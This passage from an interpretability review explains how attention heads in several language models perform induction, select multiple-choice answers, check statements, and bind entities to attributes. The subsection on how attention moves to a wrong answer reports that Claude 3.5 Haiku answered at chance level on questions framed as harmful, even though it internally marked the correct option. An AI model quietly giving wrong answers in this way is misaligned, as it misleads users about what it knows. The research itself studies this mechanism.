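| Plus the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Plus the last three tokens in queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Plus the full behavior of four first-layer heads | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |

The simple account works best for the values and worst for the queries, so it describes what the heads copy much better than how they select it. Part of the missing information came from the two tokens before the current one, which suggests that the heads respond more strongly when a longer sequence matches. The last hypothesis restores most of the performance but explains less about how the first-layer heads work. A more specific version, which treats three of those heads as always attending to the current token when they contribute to the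 queries, recovered 86% of the performance.

In each row, the combined result is within two percentage points of the product of the other three. For the simple circuit, the product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36, and the measured result is 0.35. This fits a mechanism in which the query, key and value all have to be right, so an error in one also prevents the model from using the information in the others.

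### "Aunt Sally" in a frozen graph

Given a prompt that mentions visits to "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off at "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". In the frozen attribution graph, features on the earlier word "Sally" have strong edges to the output and to features that promote "Sally" as the next word. The graph shows only that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally". The researchers who developed attribution graphs acknowledged that this might be seen as "a kind of regression", because earlier methods had already explained induction in small models.

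The graph would look much the same if the model simply copied the most recent name. To rule that out, researchers need to know why the heads at the second "Aunt" attended to "Sally".

Kamath and colleagues analyzed the heads that carried these edges with QK attribution, which splits an attention score into contributions from pairs of query and key features. They found one kind of matching that favors any name and another that favors the names of aunts and uncles. The mechanism therefore partly resembles the crude strategy of copying a name, but the second kind of matching makes the choice more specific.

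To test this, they steered the "name of aunt/uncle" features on "Sally" only in the QK circuits of the heads that contributed most to the edges between the two tokens, roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. When they removed the features from the key side, the model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. The intervention left the value input unchanged, so the heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it. This is good causal evidence that, at least on this prompt, the features matter for selecting the token.

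Kamath and colleagues also examined the earlier step, in which information about "Aunt" reaches the first "Sally". Most of the edges between these two words connected an "Aunt" feature to a feature meaning "the last token was Aunt", which the two-step circuit requires. Nearly all the strong edges passed through the same few heads. Those heads' attention scores came mostly from "first name" features at "Sally" matching features for titles that precede names, such as "Aunt" and "Mr." A pure previous-token head would attend to the preceding word whatever it meant. The heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku seem to use meaning as well, although the analysis left out position, which may matter just as much.

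### Two matches in "Aunt Mary Sue"

A longer name shows that one head can make several comparisons at once. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found two independent matches between the second "Mary" and "Sue":

| Query feature | Key feature: token after "Mary" | Key feature: name of aunt/uncle |
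|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | strong | weak |
| Name of aunt/uncle | weak | strong |

A QK circuit needs a rank of at least 2 to produce this pattern. With a rank of 1, each entry would be the product of one number for its row and one for its column, so two large entries on the diagonal would require at least one large entry off it. This requirement helps explain why researchers have had trouble replacing attention heads with units that match along a single dimension.

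The "Mary" match is ordinary induction, while the other match depends on what kind of name the sentence calls for. Kamath and colleagues call even this account a great simplification. Other pairs also contributed, such as the query's constant bias with general name features, which suggests these heads tend to attend to names on any prompt.

He et al. found a similar mixture in Pythia-160M, using their replacement attention units. One unit copies only the word "you". Its query uses features for the current token, and its key uses features for the previous token, as in the simple circuit. It matches words that often come before "you", such as "thank" and "with". But the key also uses a feature that recognizes "you" itself. Two heads in the original model share this unit's function almost equally, so analyzing either head would capture only part of it.

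This evidence qualifies a claim by Olsson and colleagues that information about the attended token is "quite irrelevant" to where an induction head attends. That may describe the small models they analyzed well, but in these cases the token's identity or type also affects its attention score.

### Matching by rhyme and meaning

Some heads perform induction on a property of the text rather than on exact tokens. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used *HeadVis*, a tool for examining attention heads, and found that early heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku often copy literally, while middle-layer heads perform "fuzzier" versions of induction. One of these middle-layer heads attended from "gleam" in a poem to the line break after the rhyming word "dream", although "gleam" hadn't appeared before.

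QK attribution showed that a feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line matched a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. As in literal induction, the OV circuit read a line-break feature and wrote one that promotes a line break. In a frozen graph, this step would look like a line break copied from an earlier one, with the rhyme missing.

This account is based on attributions for a single pair of tokens, with no intervention on the rhyme features. Still, the researchers found other heads that match across languages, between opposites, between "aunt" and "uncle", and between the first items of two lists. The usual score for detecting induction heads misses these matches because it counts only exact repetitions.

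The OV circuit doesn't always complete the copying itself, however. In a 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues studied an induction head that also helps with translation. Given a sentence in English, French and German, the head attends to the earlier word that corresponds to the next one. But it doesn't always raise the next word's logit directly, and the researchers suspect that later layers process its output further. Another head, tested on lists whose labels depended on pairs of categories such as "month" and "fruit", gave about 65% of its attention to earlier examples of the right combination. Both heads also performed literal induction on random tokens.

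Composition through keys can also make a head attend to a word that looks irrelevant. In a text about a trip to Zambia, Luger and colleagues found a head that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The strongest interaction was between an "Ivory Coast" feature in the query and a "Zambian" feature in the key. An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian nonprofit and written the Zambian features at the position of "a".

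When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With other African countries it was usually well above 0.08, with a median of 0.27. These results support the interaction between the two countries' features, but they don't directly test the earlier head. To test it, the researchers would have had to remove its contribution to the key. Without that contribution, nothing about the word "a" explains the attention.

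### Separate routes for tokens and concepts

Copying a word such as "windowpane" also requires a model to treat several tokens as one unit. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters each and found that the models copy individual tokens and whole concepts through largely different attention heads.

They looked for these heads by patching. Their original prompts repeated a sequence of random tokens followed by a name or phrase of several tokens. In the contrast prompts, the first half was different, so there was nothing to copy. At the position just before the phrase was due to repeat, they replaced one head's output in the contrast run with its output from the original run. A head that copies a whole concept should raise the probability of the phrase's second token, even though the first token comes next.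 For token-copying heads, they used random tokens throughout and measured the probability of the next token.

The two kinds of heads also attended to different places. Llama-2-7b splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". When this word came next, the token heads attended to "window" and the concept heads to "ane", at the end of the word, where models often store its meaning. Across all the heads in this model, scores for copying tokens correlated with attention to the next token (0.63) and scores for copying concepts with attention to the last token of the phrase (0.44), though some heads did both.

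The researchers then replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring heads with average values. Without the token heads, Llama-2-7b could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still translate words. Without the concept heads, it became worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. It could copy English words in both cases, since either route was enough. The results for Pythia-6.9b were less clear.

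Removing 32 token heads made Llama-2-7b paraphrase a sentence that it would otherwise have copied exactly. With the same number removed, Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop in a shorter form with the same meaning. This is strong evidence that copying exact tokens and copying meaning use separate routes. But replacing a head's output removes both its choice of which token to attend to and the information it copies from that token, so the experiment can't show which of the two makes the routes different.

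A frozen graph could show that information came from both "window" and "ane", but it wouldn't explain why each set of heads attended to a different end of the word. An edge can also combine many heads that make similar copies. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) tested models on repeated random sequences and found 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models. Models with a separate built-in head for copying formed only four, and one of these usually did most of the induction. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) suggests that ordinary models have seemingly redundant induction heads because some match long prefixes and others match short ones.

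### In-context learning without matching

A model can also use earlier text without looking for a matching token. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer models on sequences of ten symbols. A hidden table set the probability of one symbol following another, and the model had to infer these probabilities from the sequence. The researchers varied the number of tables used in training, then traced the circuits by replacing the signal on one connection at a time with its average, treating connections to queries, keys and values separately.

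With more than about 94 tables, the models formed an induction circuit. The first attention layer marked each symbol with the one before it, and the second matched these marks to the current symbol. The queries, keys and values all passed mainly through the first MLP, which the textbook circuit doesn't need.

When there were few tables, the models memorized them and used the sequence to identify which one applied. The second attention layer spread its attention over the whole sequence and averaged information about pairs of neighboring symbols. The second MLP combined this average with the current symbol to predict the next one. When the researchers inserted the average from a sequence with a different table, the model's predictions followed that table.

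A frozen graph should lose much less information about the memorizing circuit than about the induction circuit, even though both models learn from context. In the memorizing circuit, the second layer's attention is diffuse, and most of the relevant information is in what it averages. In the induction circuit, the attention pattern contains the result of the comparison.

The circuit a model uses can also change during training. With about 94 to 7,000 tables, the models first formed the induction circuit and later moved toward memorization. The upper limit is an estimate because the change becomes very slow near it. It is uncertain how far these results apply to large language models, which learn from much more varied data.

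### Choosing among several matches

If a story mentions Aunt Sally and later Aunt Jane, the model records at each name that the previous token was "Aunt". At the next "Aunt", the simple circuit gives both names the same attention score, and therefore the same attention weight. For "Jane" to get nine times as much attention as "Sally", its score would have to be higher by ln 9, or about 2.2.

Gibson and colleagues found that the second layer of their simplified model of the induction circuit developed no preference for position. It averaged over all the matches, which is the right strategy for their data because older examples are as informative as recent ones. In ordinary text, the latest mention is often more informative. In one example from *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, an induction head processing "Mrs. Dursley, Mr. Dursley, Dudley Dursley" attended to the most recent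 earlier occurrence of the relevant token, but the experiments don't explain why.

A longer match can sometimes settle the choice. After "Aunt Mary", a head that compares two tokens can favor "Sue" over the name of an aunt who isn't called Mary. This doesn't help when the preceding words are identical.

The same problem arises in the earlier step. In a sentence that mentions "Mr. Jones and Aunt Sally", the word "Sally" needs to receive information from "Aunt" rather than from "Mr." Kamath and colleagues found an interaction between first names and titles, but it would favor both titles. They expect the most recent title to receive the most attention, but left the role of position for later work.

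## Choosing an answer and checking a statement

Induction heads find a token by matching words, sounds or meanings. In some tasks, the matching involves a judgment, such as which option answers a question or whether a statement is true. The model's answer then depends on where a few heads attend, so a graph that freezes attention leaves out the judgment.

### "In what year did World War II end?"

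Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B" to a multiple-choice question with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. In the frozen-attention graph that Ameisen and colleagues built, a feature for tokens that follow "(B)" feeds the output "B". The letter "B" in the prompt also feeds it directly. The graph would look much the same if the model always picked the second option.

Further investigation turned up three features that are active on the correct options of multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that they play a crucial role. This led to a hypothesis, which Kamath and colleagues later set out in four steps:

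1. Information about the letter "B" moves to the token "1945".
2. A "correct answer" feature is active on "1945".
3. At the end of the prompt, a query feature matches the "correct answer" feature, so a head attends to "1945" and copies the information about "B".
4. That information leads later heads to attend to the letter "B" itself.

Ameisen and colleagues presented their hypothesis as largely conjecture. They noted, for example, that the model might instead bind "B" and "1945" together with a shared vector and attend directly to the letter.

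A frozen graph can't test the third and fourth steps. Kamath and colleagues used head loadings to find the fairly small group of heads that carried the edges to "B", then used QK attribution to split their attention scores. "Correct answer" features on the key side raised the scores by interacting with the query's constant bias, which inclines these heads to attend to correct answers on any prompt, and with query features that indicate a multiple-choice answer comes next.

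The researchers then steered the "correct answer" features on the key side. When they suppressed the features on option B and added them to option A, the answer changed to A, and the same procedure with option C changed it to C. This is good evidence that the features determine which option the heads select. It doesn't show exactly where the heads read them, because each intervention covered every token from the start of one option's text to the start of the next, including the line break and the next letter.

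The trace stopped at the preceding step, where the model recognizes the correct option. The graph suggests that the "correct answer" features combine features for 1945 as the end of the war, on the same token, with "end of World War II" features in the question. But error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens. The experiment therefore explains how the model uses the "correct answer" features, but not how it determines that 1945 is correct.

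### Letters and contents in Chinchilla

Two years earlier, in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) used patching to study how DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B answers multiple-choice questions. The exam questions came from the MMLU benchmark and required the model both to know the answer and to produce its letter. Chinchilla 7B scored 26% when it had to give the letter, about the same as guessing, and 32% when scored on the text of the answers. The 70B model scored 68% with letters and 65% with text.

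Forty-five components, 32 of them attention heads, accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect on the correct letter. Some of these heads always favored one letter or attended about equally to all four. Others, called "correct letter" heads, attended from the final token to the letter of the correct option and copied it.

These heads can't rely on a "correct answer" mark at the letter. The letter comes before the option's text, and a token receives no information from later tokens, so the key at "B" can't indicate that "1945" is right. Lieberum and colleagues checked this by splitting each query and key into its average over many prompts (q_μ and k_μ) and the deviation from that average (q_δ and k_δ):

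q · k = q_μ · k_μ + q_δ · k_μ + q_μ · k_δ + q_δ · k_δ

Only the fourth term identified the answer. If the heads used one generic query for whichever letter is correct, the third term would have identified it. The query therefore changes with the answer, and it seems to encode something like "the second item in the list". Three dimensions were enough to reproduce the heads' attention to A, B, C and D. With random letters as labels, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the loss, so the feature is partly specific to the usual labels.

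Path patching into the queries traced this information to earlier heads, which the researchers call content gatherers. These heads attend from the final token to the end of the correct option's text and pass information to the correct letter heads. This closely resembles the last two steps of the hypothesis about Claude, in which one head finds the right content and later heads find its letter.

The two studies describe different stages, which is why they seem to disagree about whether heads have a general preference for correct answers. A key can contain information about whether an option is correct only if it is within or after the option's text, not at the option's letter. Lieberum and colleagues didn't learn how the content gatherers come to attend to the right text. The "correct answer" features in Claude are a plausible explanation, but nobody has shown that Chinchilla has them. Wiegreffe,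 Tafjord and colleagues (2024) also traced the choice of letter to attention in the middle layers of other models, and found that later layers mainly increase the chosen letter's probability.

### When the question comes last

A LessWrong post, *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, objects that such features can explain a model's choice only if the model can judge each option as soon as it has read it. The model can't do this if the question comes after the options. It also can't do this when asked which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors, because whether the first hand wins depends on the second.

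Models can still answer when the question comes last. On a set of easy science questions, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 98.6% with the question first and 91.8% with the question last. For three combinations of a Llama 3 model and a question type, the post ranks attention heads by their direct contribution to the correct answer. In each combination, nearly the same heads ranked highest for both orders. The post concludes that "correct answer" features can't be the main mechanism.

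The argument does show that they can't be the only one. The evidence about heads is weaker, because two prompts can use the same final heads but form their queries differently. Chinchilla's correct letter heads, for example, need only a query that identifies the right item. An earlier head could supply that query by finding a marked option when the question comes first, or by comparing the question with each option when the question comes last. The post acknowledges that a ranking by direct effect could miss such a difference. Splitting the earlier heads' attention scores for both orders would test for it.

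### How attention moves to a wrong answer

A model can also mark the right option and still choose the wrong one. In preliminary work in *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two options each, and it answered all of them correctly. When a statement before the question suggested that the user would use the answer to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the level of guessing.

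The "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in 93% of cases, so the model still mostly identified the right answer. However, the heads that normally select the answer often attended more to the wrong option. Goel and colleagues traced this largely to a query feature that is active when the model refuses a harmful request and offers an alternative. Its interaction with "harm detection" features on the key side lowers the attention score. The interaction strength was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features. The refusal feature interacted very little with the "correct answer" features.

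Suppressing the refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%, and so did suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads. A frozen graph of a wrong answer would show the model copying the wrong letter, but not that the right option still had its mark or that a second interaction had outweighed it. The role of the keys is less well understood. Suppressing the harm feature on the correct option didn't reliably restore the right answer, whereas adding it to the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%.

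Persuasion can redirect attention through the keys instead. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) took questions that four open models had answered correctly and added passages arguing for a wrong option. They then replaced one component's output at a time with its value from a neutral prompt, and found that a few middle-layer attention heads had by far the largest effect. In Llama 3, the most important was head 24 in layer 17.

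This head copies whichever option it attends to. When Sun and colleagues passed each option's average representation through the head's OV circuit, the result had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with what the head writes when it chooses that option. The head's attention depends mainly on a single direction in the options' representations. Earlier heads read key words in the persuasive passage and change the options' values along this direction, which moves the attention to the wrong option. The researchers could steer the model's choice by changing only the values along this direction.

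### "The color of a banana is yellow?"

When asked to answer yes or no, Claude 3.5 Haiku says "Yes" if the question is whether bananas are yellow and "No" if it is whether they are red. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model does this by recalling the color of bananas and comparing it with the color in the question.

The researchers traced "Yes" back to "correct answer" features and then to a feature for plausible properties of things. They traced "No" back to features for false statements about equalities and then to a feature for discordant statements. The strong inputs to both the plausible-properties and discordant-statements features came from the word "banana" and were similar, with some features for bananas and others for nouns in general. The small differences between these inputs did not explain the opposite answers.

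The explanation was in the heads that carried the edges. "Concordance heads" carried them in the yellow case and "discordance heads" in the red case. Both kinds of head compare color features on the query side with banana features on the key side, but with opposite signs:

| Query and key features | Effect on concordance heads' score | Effect on discordance heads' score |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow and banana | raises it | lowers it |
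| Red and banana | lowers it | raises it |

When the concordance heads attend to "banana", their OV circuits turn the features there into "plausible property" features. When the discordance heads attend to it, their OV circuits turn those features into "discordant statement" features.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a banana feature has an activation of 1, and that the concordance head passes it to "plausible" and the discordance head passes it to "discordant", each with a strength of 2. With "yellow", the concordance head gives "banana" an attention weight of 0.8 and the discordance head gives it 0.05, so the feature's edges are 1.6 to "plausible" and 0.1 to "discordant". With "red", the weights and the edges are reversed. Frozen graphs of the two prompts would show the same feature supporting opposite verdicts. They would show no edges from the colors through these heads, even though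 the colors are the only difference between the prompts.

A standard graph sums each edge over all heads, so it also hides the clue that led to the explanation, which was that different heads were responsible. Kamath and colleagues saw this only after they separated the edges by head, and it told them which heads' queries and keys to examine.

To test the account, the researchers changed only the query inputs of these heads on the yellow prompt, adding a "red" feature and suppressing a "yellow" one. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended to it more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No", even at moderate steering strengths. Because the word "banana" and its features stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the comparison takes place in the attention scores.

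Scaling the output of a single concordance or discordance head could also reverse the answer. However, turning "No" into "Yes" through concordance heads took stronger steering than turning "Yes" into "No" through discordance heads. As one possible reading, Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may check different aspects of a statement, all of which have to be right, while one clear mismatch is enough to reject it. A person can likewise reject 24 × 4 = 1023331 without doing the multiplication.

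### Checking a sum

The same heads seem to help the model check arithmetic. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" to "18+5=23?" and "No" to "18+6=23?". At "23", the concordance heads attend more to the second number in the correct sum, and the discordance heads attend more to it in the incorrect sum. The query contains a feature for numbers separated by an interval of 5, which interacts with the "5" or "6" feature in the key. The signs of these interactions follow the same pattern as in the banana example.

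The model therefore seems to detect that 23 belongs to a sequence rising in fives and to check whether the second number fits. Kamath and colleagues saw no clear sign that it first adds the two numbers and then compares the total with 23. The evidence for this case is limited to attention weights and attributions, because the steering tests used the banana prompt.

Small open models also check arithmetic without using the correct result, even though they can compute it. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters on short worked solutions. One solution contains the equation 5 + 8 = 16 but ends with Jane having 13 apples. The models rely on "consistency heads", which attend strongly from the digits of the final answer to those of the result written in the equation when the digits match.

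This check fails when the solution repeats the error, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." Qwen-2.5-1.5B was only about 12% accurate on such prompts, though all four models could give the correct sum every time. The model detected far more of the repeated errors when the researchers replaced the activations of six consistency heads with those from prompts where the error appears only once. As a control, they also patched six other heads.

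The order of the layers helps explain the failure. The consistency check happens in the lower and middle layers, but a simple classifier could read the correct sum from the model's activations only in the higher layers. Copying information from layer 22 back to layer 1 greatly improved the detection of repeated errors. The heads that perform this check use a cruder test than Claude's heads do. They compare two written numbers, while Claude's heads compare the stated total with one of the numbers in the sum.

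### Opposites in French

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Le contraire de 'petit' est" ("The opposite of 'small' is") with "grand". The frozen graph has edges from features for smallness to features for largeness, which suggests that some heads turn a meaning into its opposite. The graph doesn't explain why they do this here but not after every mention of "petit".

Heads of this kind are common. Another LessWrong post, *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models*, passed 108 words through the OV circuits of the heads in 13 open models of up to about 3 billion parameters. In 11 of the models, at least one head mapped many words to their opposites. The best head in Pythia-1B ranked the expected opposite first for just over 60% of the words, and some of its errors were reasonable, such as "soft" for "loud". This method can't show when a head attends to a word.

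Kamath and colleagues found that in Claude, a limited group of heads carried the edges from small to large, and that "opposite" features on the query side raised these heads' attention scores. Suppressing these features made "grand" much less likely, and the model began to predict "petit" or similar words such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but weaker effect. So "contraire" affects the answer at least partly by causing these heads to attend to the adjective, and a frozen graph has no edge for this influence.

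### The answer-selection head on ordinary text

Heads can behave differently on broader text, so Luger and colleagues examined how one of the heads that select multiple-choice answers behaves on ordinary text. None of the examples on which it was most active was a multiple-choice question.

QK attribution nevertheless revealed a common pattern. The keys contained features that mark some content as relevant, and the queries contained features indicating that the model was about to produce that content. In one example, the content was the result of a function that classifies sentiment, and in another it was part of a dialogue between two speakers. The OV circuit copied whatever was stored at the attended token.

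Different examples used entirely different features, so the head might do several unrelated things. To check this, the researchers passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and looked for other features that these weights map to a similar direction. They found features that mark other kinds of relevant content, although these point in almost unrelated directions in the residual stream. The head therefore seems to respond to many such features in the same way. This could help explain how the same heads answer questions in either order.

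Luger and colleagues think the head probably has one general function but aren't fully convinced. They studied only a few examples in detail, and their description is too loose to predict what the head will do on new text.

### Attending to the city that doesn't belong

They made a more precise prediction about another middle-layer head, the one that attended from "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in a text about Zambia. In a sentence the researchers wrote, it attended from "Europe" to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe. They then generated 185 sentences, each stating that five cities are all in the same country when one of them is not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

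The researchers call this same-set suppression, and the QK circuit shows how it works. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have somewhat similar representations, with an average cosine similarity of +0.17. After the head's query and key weights transform them, the average is −0.47, compared with +0.01 for a country and cities elsewhere. Interactions between features in the discordance heads' QK circuits also tend to be negative, but nobody has shown that these are the same heads that perform same-set suppression.

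A foreign city can thus receive the most attention without any positive match to the country. Suppose that, in a sentence about France, four French cities each have a score of −2 and Osaka has a score of 0. Over these five tokens alone, softmax gives Osaka a weight of 0.65 and each French city 0.09. A frozen graph would show that information comes mainly from Osaka, but not why. Splitting Osaka's own score into feature pairs wouldn't explain this either, because the cause is the French cities' negative scores.

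The pattern is much less clear in ordinary text. Some of the head's strongest examples have nothing to do with places, and others link places in the same region with no odd one out. One reason is that the head responds to features, which may not match the visible word. In the Zambia text, for example, the word "a" counted as a place because Zambian features were active on it. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, reduced the attention to "a" almost as much as replacing it with "Zambia" had, as same-set suppression predicts.

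## Entity binding and variable lookup

A text often mentions several things of the same kind, each with its own attribute, as in "Ann loves tea, Joe loves jam." To answer "What does Joe love?", a language model has to keep track of who loves what. Researchers call this binding. The pairs are new in every text, so the model can't look them up in its weights and has to represent them in its activations.

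Simple induction isn't enough here because "loves" comes before both "tea" and "jam", so a previous-token head writes the same information at each. For an attention head to read "jam" and not "tea", the key at "jam" has to contain something that matches the question about Joe. By analogy with computer memory, this matching information is the address, which the head uses to choose a token. The content is what the head then copies from that token, in this case "jam" itself.

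A frozen attribution graph records only the content. If the question is about Ann instead, the strongest edge to the output comes from "tea" rather than "jam". The two prompts differ only in the name in the question. The graph does not show that name's effect on this head, which comes through the query, or the effect of the address at "jam", which comes through the key.

### Binding vectors

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model with prompts that placed two people in the capitals of two countries, such as Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. The model then had to say which city Bob lives in. Their hypothesis was that the model marks both members of a pair with the same abstract label, a binding ID, by adding a vector to each:

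Z_E = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

Z_A = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Z_E and Z_A are the activations at the entity (Alice) and the attribute (France). The f terms represent the words themselves, and the b terms depend only on k, the pair's index. To answer a question about an entity, the model would look up the attribute whose binding ID matches the entity's.

The researchers couldn't observe the b vectors directly, but they could estimate the difference between two of them. They averaged the activations at the second country over many prompts and subtracted the average for the first country. The countries cancel out, which leaves b_A(1) − b_A(0). They could then swap the two binding IDs, but not the countries, by adding this difference to the first country's activations and subtracting it from the second's.

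When they did so, the model's accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because it now gave Alice's city for Bob and Bob's for Alice. Exchanging the people's IDs instead had the same effect. When the researchers exchanged both, accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. The recovery means that the answer depends on whether the person's ID matches the city's, rather than on either ID alone. An attention score can measure this match by multiplying a query by a key.

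Binding vectors from one task can also work in another. In prompts with three people and three countries, the researchers erased the binding vectors, which reduced accuracy to about chance, and replaced them with vectors from other tasks. Accuracy rose to 71% with vectors from a task about colored shapes and to 80% with vectors from a task about fruits, compared with 88% with the task's own vectors. It reached only 47% with vectors from short biographies, whose attributes are several tokens long. Binding IDs are common but not universal, since a model used a different mechanism for at least one question-answering task.

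These experiments changed the residual stream at a token in every layer, so they altered both what later heads could copy and where those heads attended. Feng and Steinhardt only speculated that certain heads compare binding vectors in their attention scores, and later studies tested this more directly.

### Three ways to find the right partner

A binding ID could be a group's place in the order of mention, such as "second pair". Feng and Steinhardt also found that shifting the position embeddings of the names or countries hardly changed the answers. The two are compatible because the residual stream can contain information about order that is separate from the rotations that represent a token's position.

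Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found in *Mixing Mechanisms* that order is only part of the explanation. They distinguish three mechanisms. In the positional mechanism, the query contains the position of the group the question is about. In the lexical mechanism, the query contains the name in the question, and the key contains a copy of the name the attribute belongs to. In the reflexive mechanism, the query contains a pointer to the answer's own token, and the model retrieved that pointer in an earlier step.

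On an ordinary prompt all three lead to the same token. To separate them, the researchers designed pairs of prompts like these:

- **Original:** Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- **Contrast:** Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

They ran the model on the original prompt but replaced the residual stream at the final token with its value from the contrast prompt. They did this in the last layer before the model retrieves an answer, where the stream contains the information for finding the answer but not the answer. Each mechanism would then produce a different response.

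| Mechanism | Information from the contrast prompt | Response on the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second group | jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | pie |

If the patch has no effect, the answer remains "tea". "Pie" is also the correct answer to the contrast prompt, so the patch might have copied a finished answer instead of a pointer. The researchers checked this with a contrast answer, "cod", that didn't appear in the original prompt. The model did not respond "cod" when they patched the same layer, but it did when they patched the next one. This is good evidence that the stream first contains a pointer, which is useless without a token to point to.

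### How the mix changes

With 20 groups, the positional mechanism dominated in Gemma-2 2B when it pointed to the first or last group, but accounted for only about 20% of responses when it pointed to one in the middle. Many other responses named an item from a nearby group. In tests with every number of groups from 3 to 20, the mechanism became less reliable for middle groups as the number grew. Simple classifiers were also less accurate at reading the middle groups' order from the model's activations, so the positional information itself seems to become less precise there. Earlier studies found the positional mechanism sufficient because they used only two or three groups, which leaves at most one in the middle.

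The other two mechanisms compensate for this imprecision, and how much the model relies on each depends on word order. In "Tim loves tea. Who loves tea?", the answer "Tim" comes before "tea", the word the question repeats. Information can't flow back from "tea" to "Tim", so the key at "Tim" can't contain "tea" and the lexical mechanism can't work. The model then relies more on the reflexive mechanism.

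To measure the mix, the researchers predicted the logit of the item in each group i with a formula:

Y_i = w_pos N(i | i_P, σ²) + w_lex 1{i = i_L} + w_ref 1{i = i_R}

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups the three mechanisms point to. N is a bell curve centered on i_P, and its width σ depends on the group's place in the list. The other two terms each add to the logit of a single group, with weights that also depend on the group.

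The table compares the formula's predictions with Gemma-2 2B's real output probabilities on sentences with three items per group, such as a performer, a style of music and an instrument. A score of 1 means the two distributions are identical.

| Mechanisms in the formula | Answer comes first | Answer in the middle | Answer comes last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| No lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
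| No reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| No positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Positional only, with a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Positional only, one exact group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for all groups | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues emphasize the contrast between their full formula and the exact positional one, which represents the earlier view and does worse than assigning equal probabilities. But much of that gap closes when the positional mechanism is modeled as an imprecise bell curve. Comparing the full formula with the bell curve alone is fairer, and it still shows that the other mechanisms clearly contribute. The formula also describes what happens when the mechanisms disagree, a situation the researchers had to create by patching. When two mechanisms indicated the same group, the model consistently gave that group's item.

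The pattern held in nine models from three families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

### The route of a reflexive pointer

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also blocked attention between particular tokens to see how the information travels. Their prompts listed objects and boxes, such as "The toy is in box B", and one version asked what a given box contains. The answer, "toy", comes before "B", so this question requires the reflexive mechanism. The steps appear to be as follows:

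1. The earlier "B" attends to "toy" and copies a pointer to it.
2. The "B" in the question attends to the earlier "B" and copies the pointer.
3. The final token attends to the "B" in the question and copies the pointer again.
4. The pointer becomes part of the final token's query, which matches the key at "toy".
5. The head copies "toy".

Blocking attention in step 2, from the "B" in the question to the earlier "B" and the token after it, reduced accuracy to 6%. When the question instead asked which box an object is in, blocking attention from the object in the question to the correct box left accuracy at 86%. The lexical mechanism doesn't need that step, because the word in the question can serve as the query by itself.

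The pointer passes through values in the first three steps and then acts through a query. A frozen graph could include the pointer's path to the final token, but it would have no edge from there to the choice of "toy".

### Addresses in queries and keys

Patching the whole residual stream can't establish that a mechanism works through attention scores. Lee and colleagues looked for the addresses in the queries and keys themselves by comparing pairs that match in a chosen property with pairs that don't. They used 3,000 prompts that each placed nine objects in nine boxes and asked where one object was. They selected nine heads that attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time.

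In these heads, a group's order usually took up two or three dimensions of the query-key space, and the object's identity took up nine or ten. These numbers did not seem to depend on how many objects were in the prompt. With so few dimensions for order, neighboring groups in a long list may become hard to distinguish, although Lee and colleagues did not test this.

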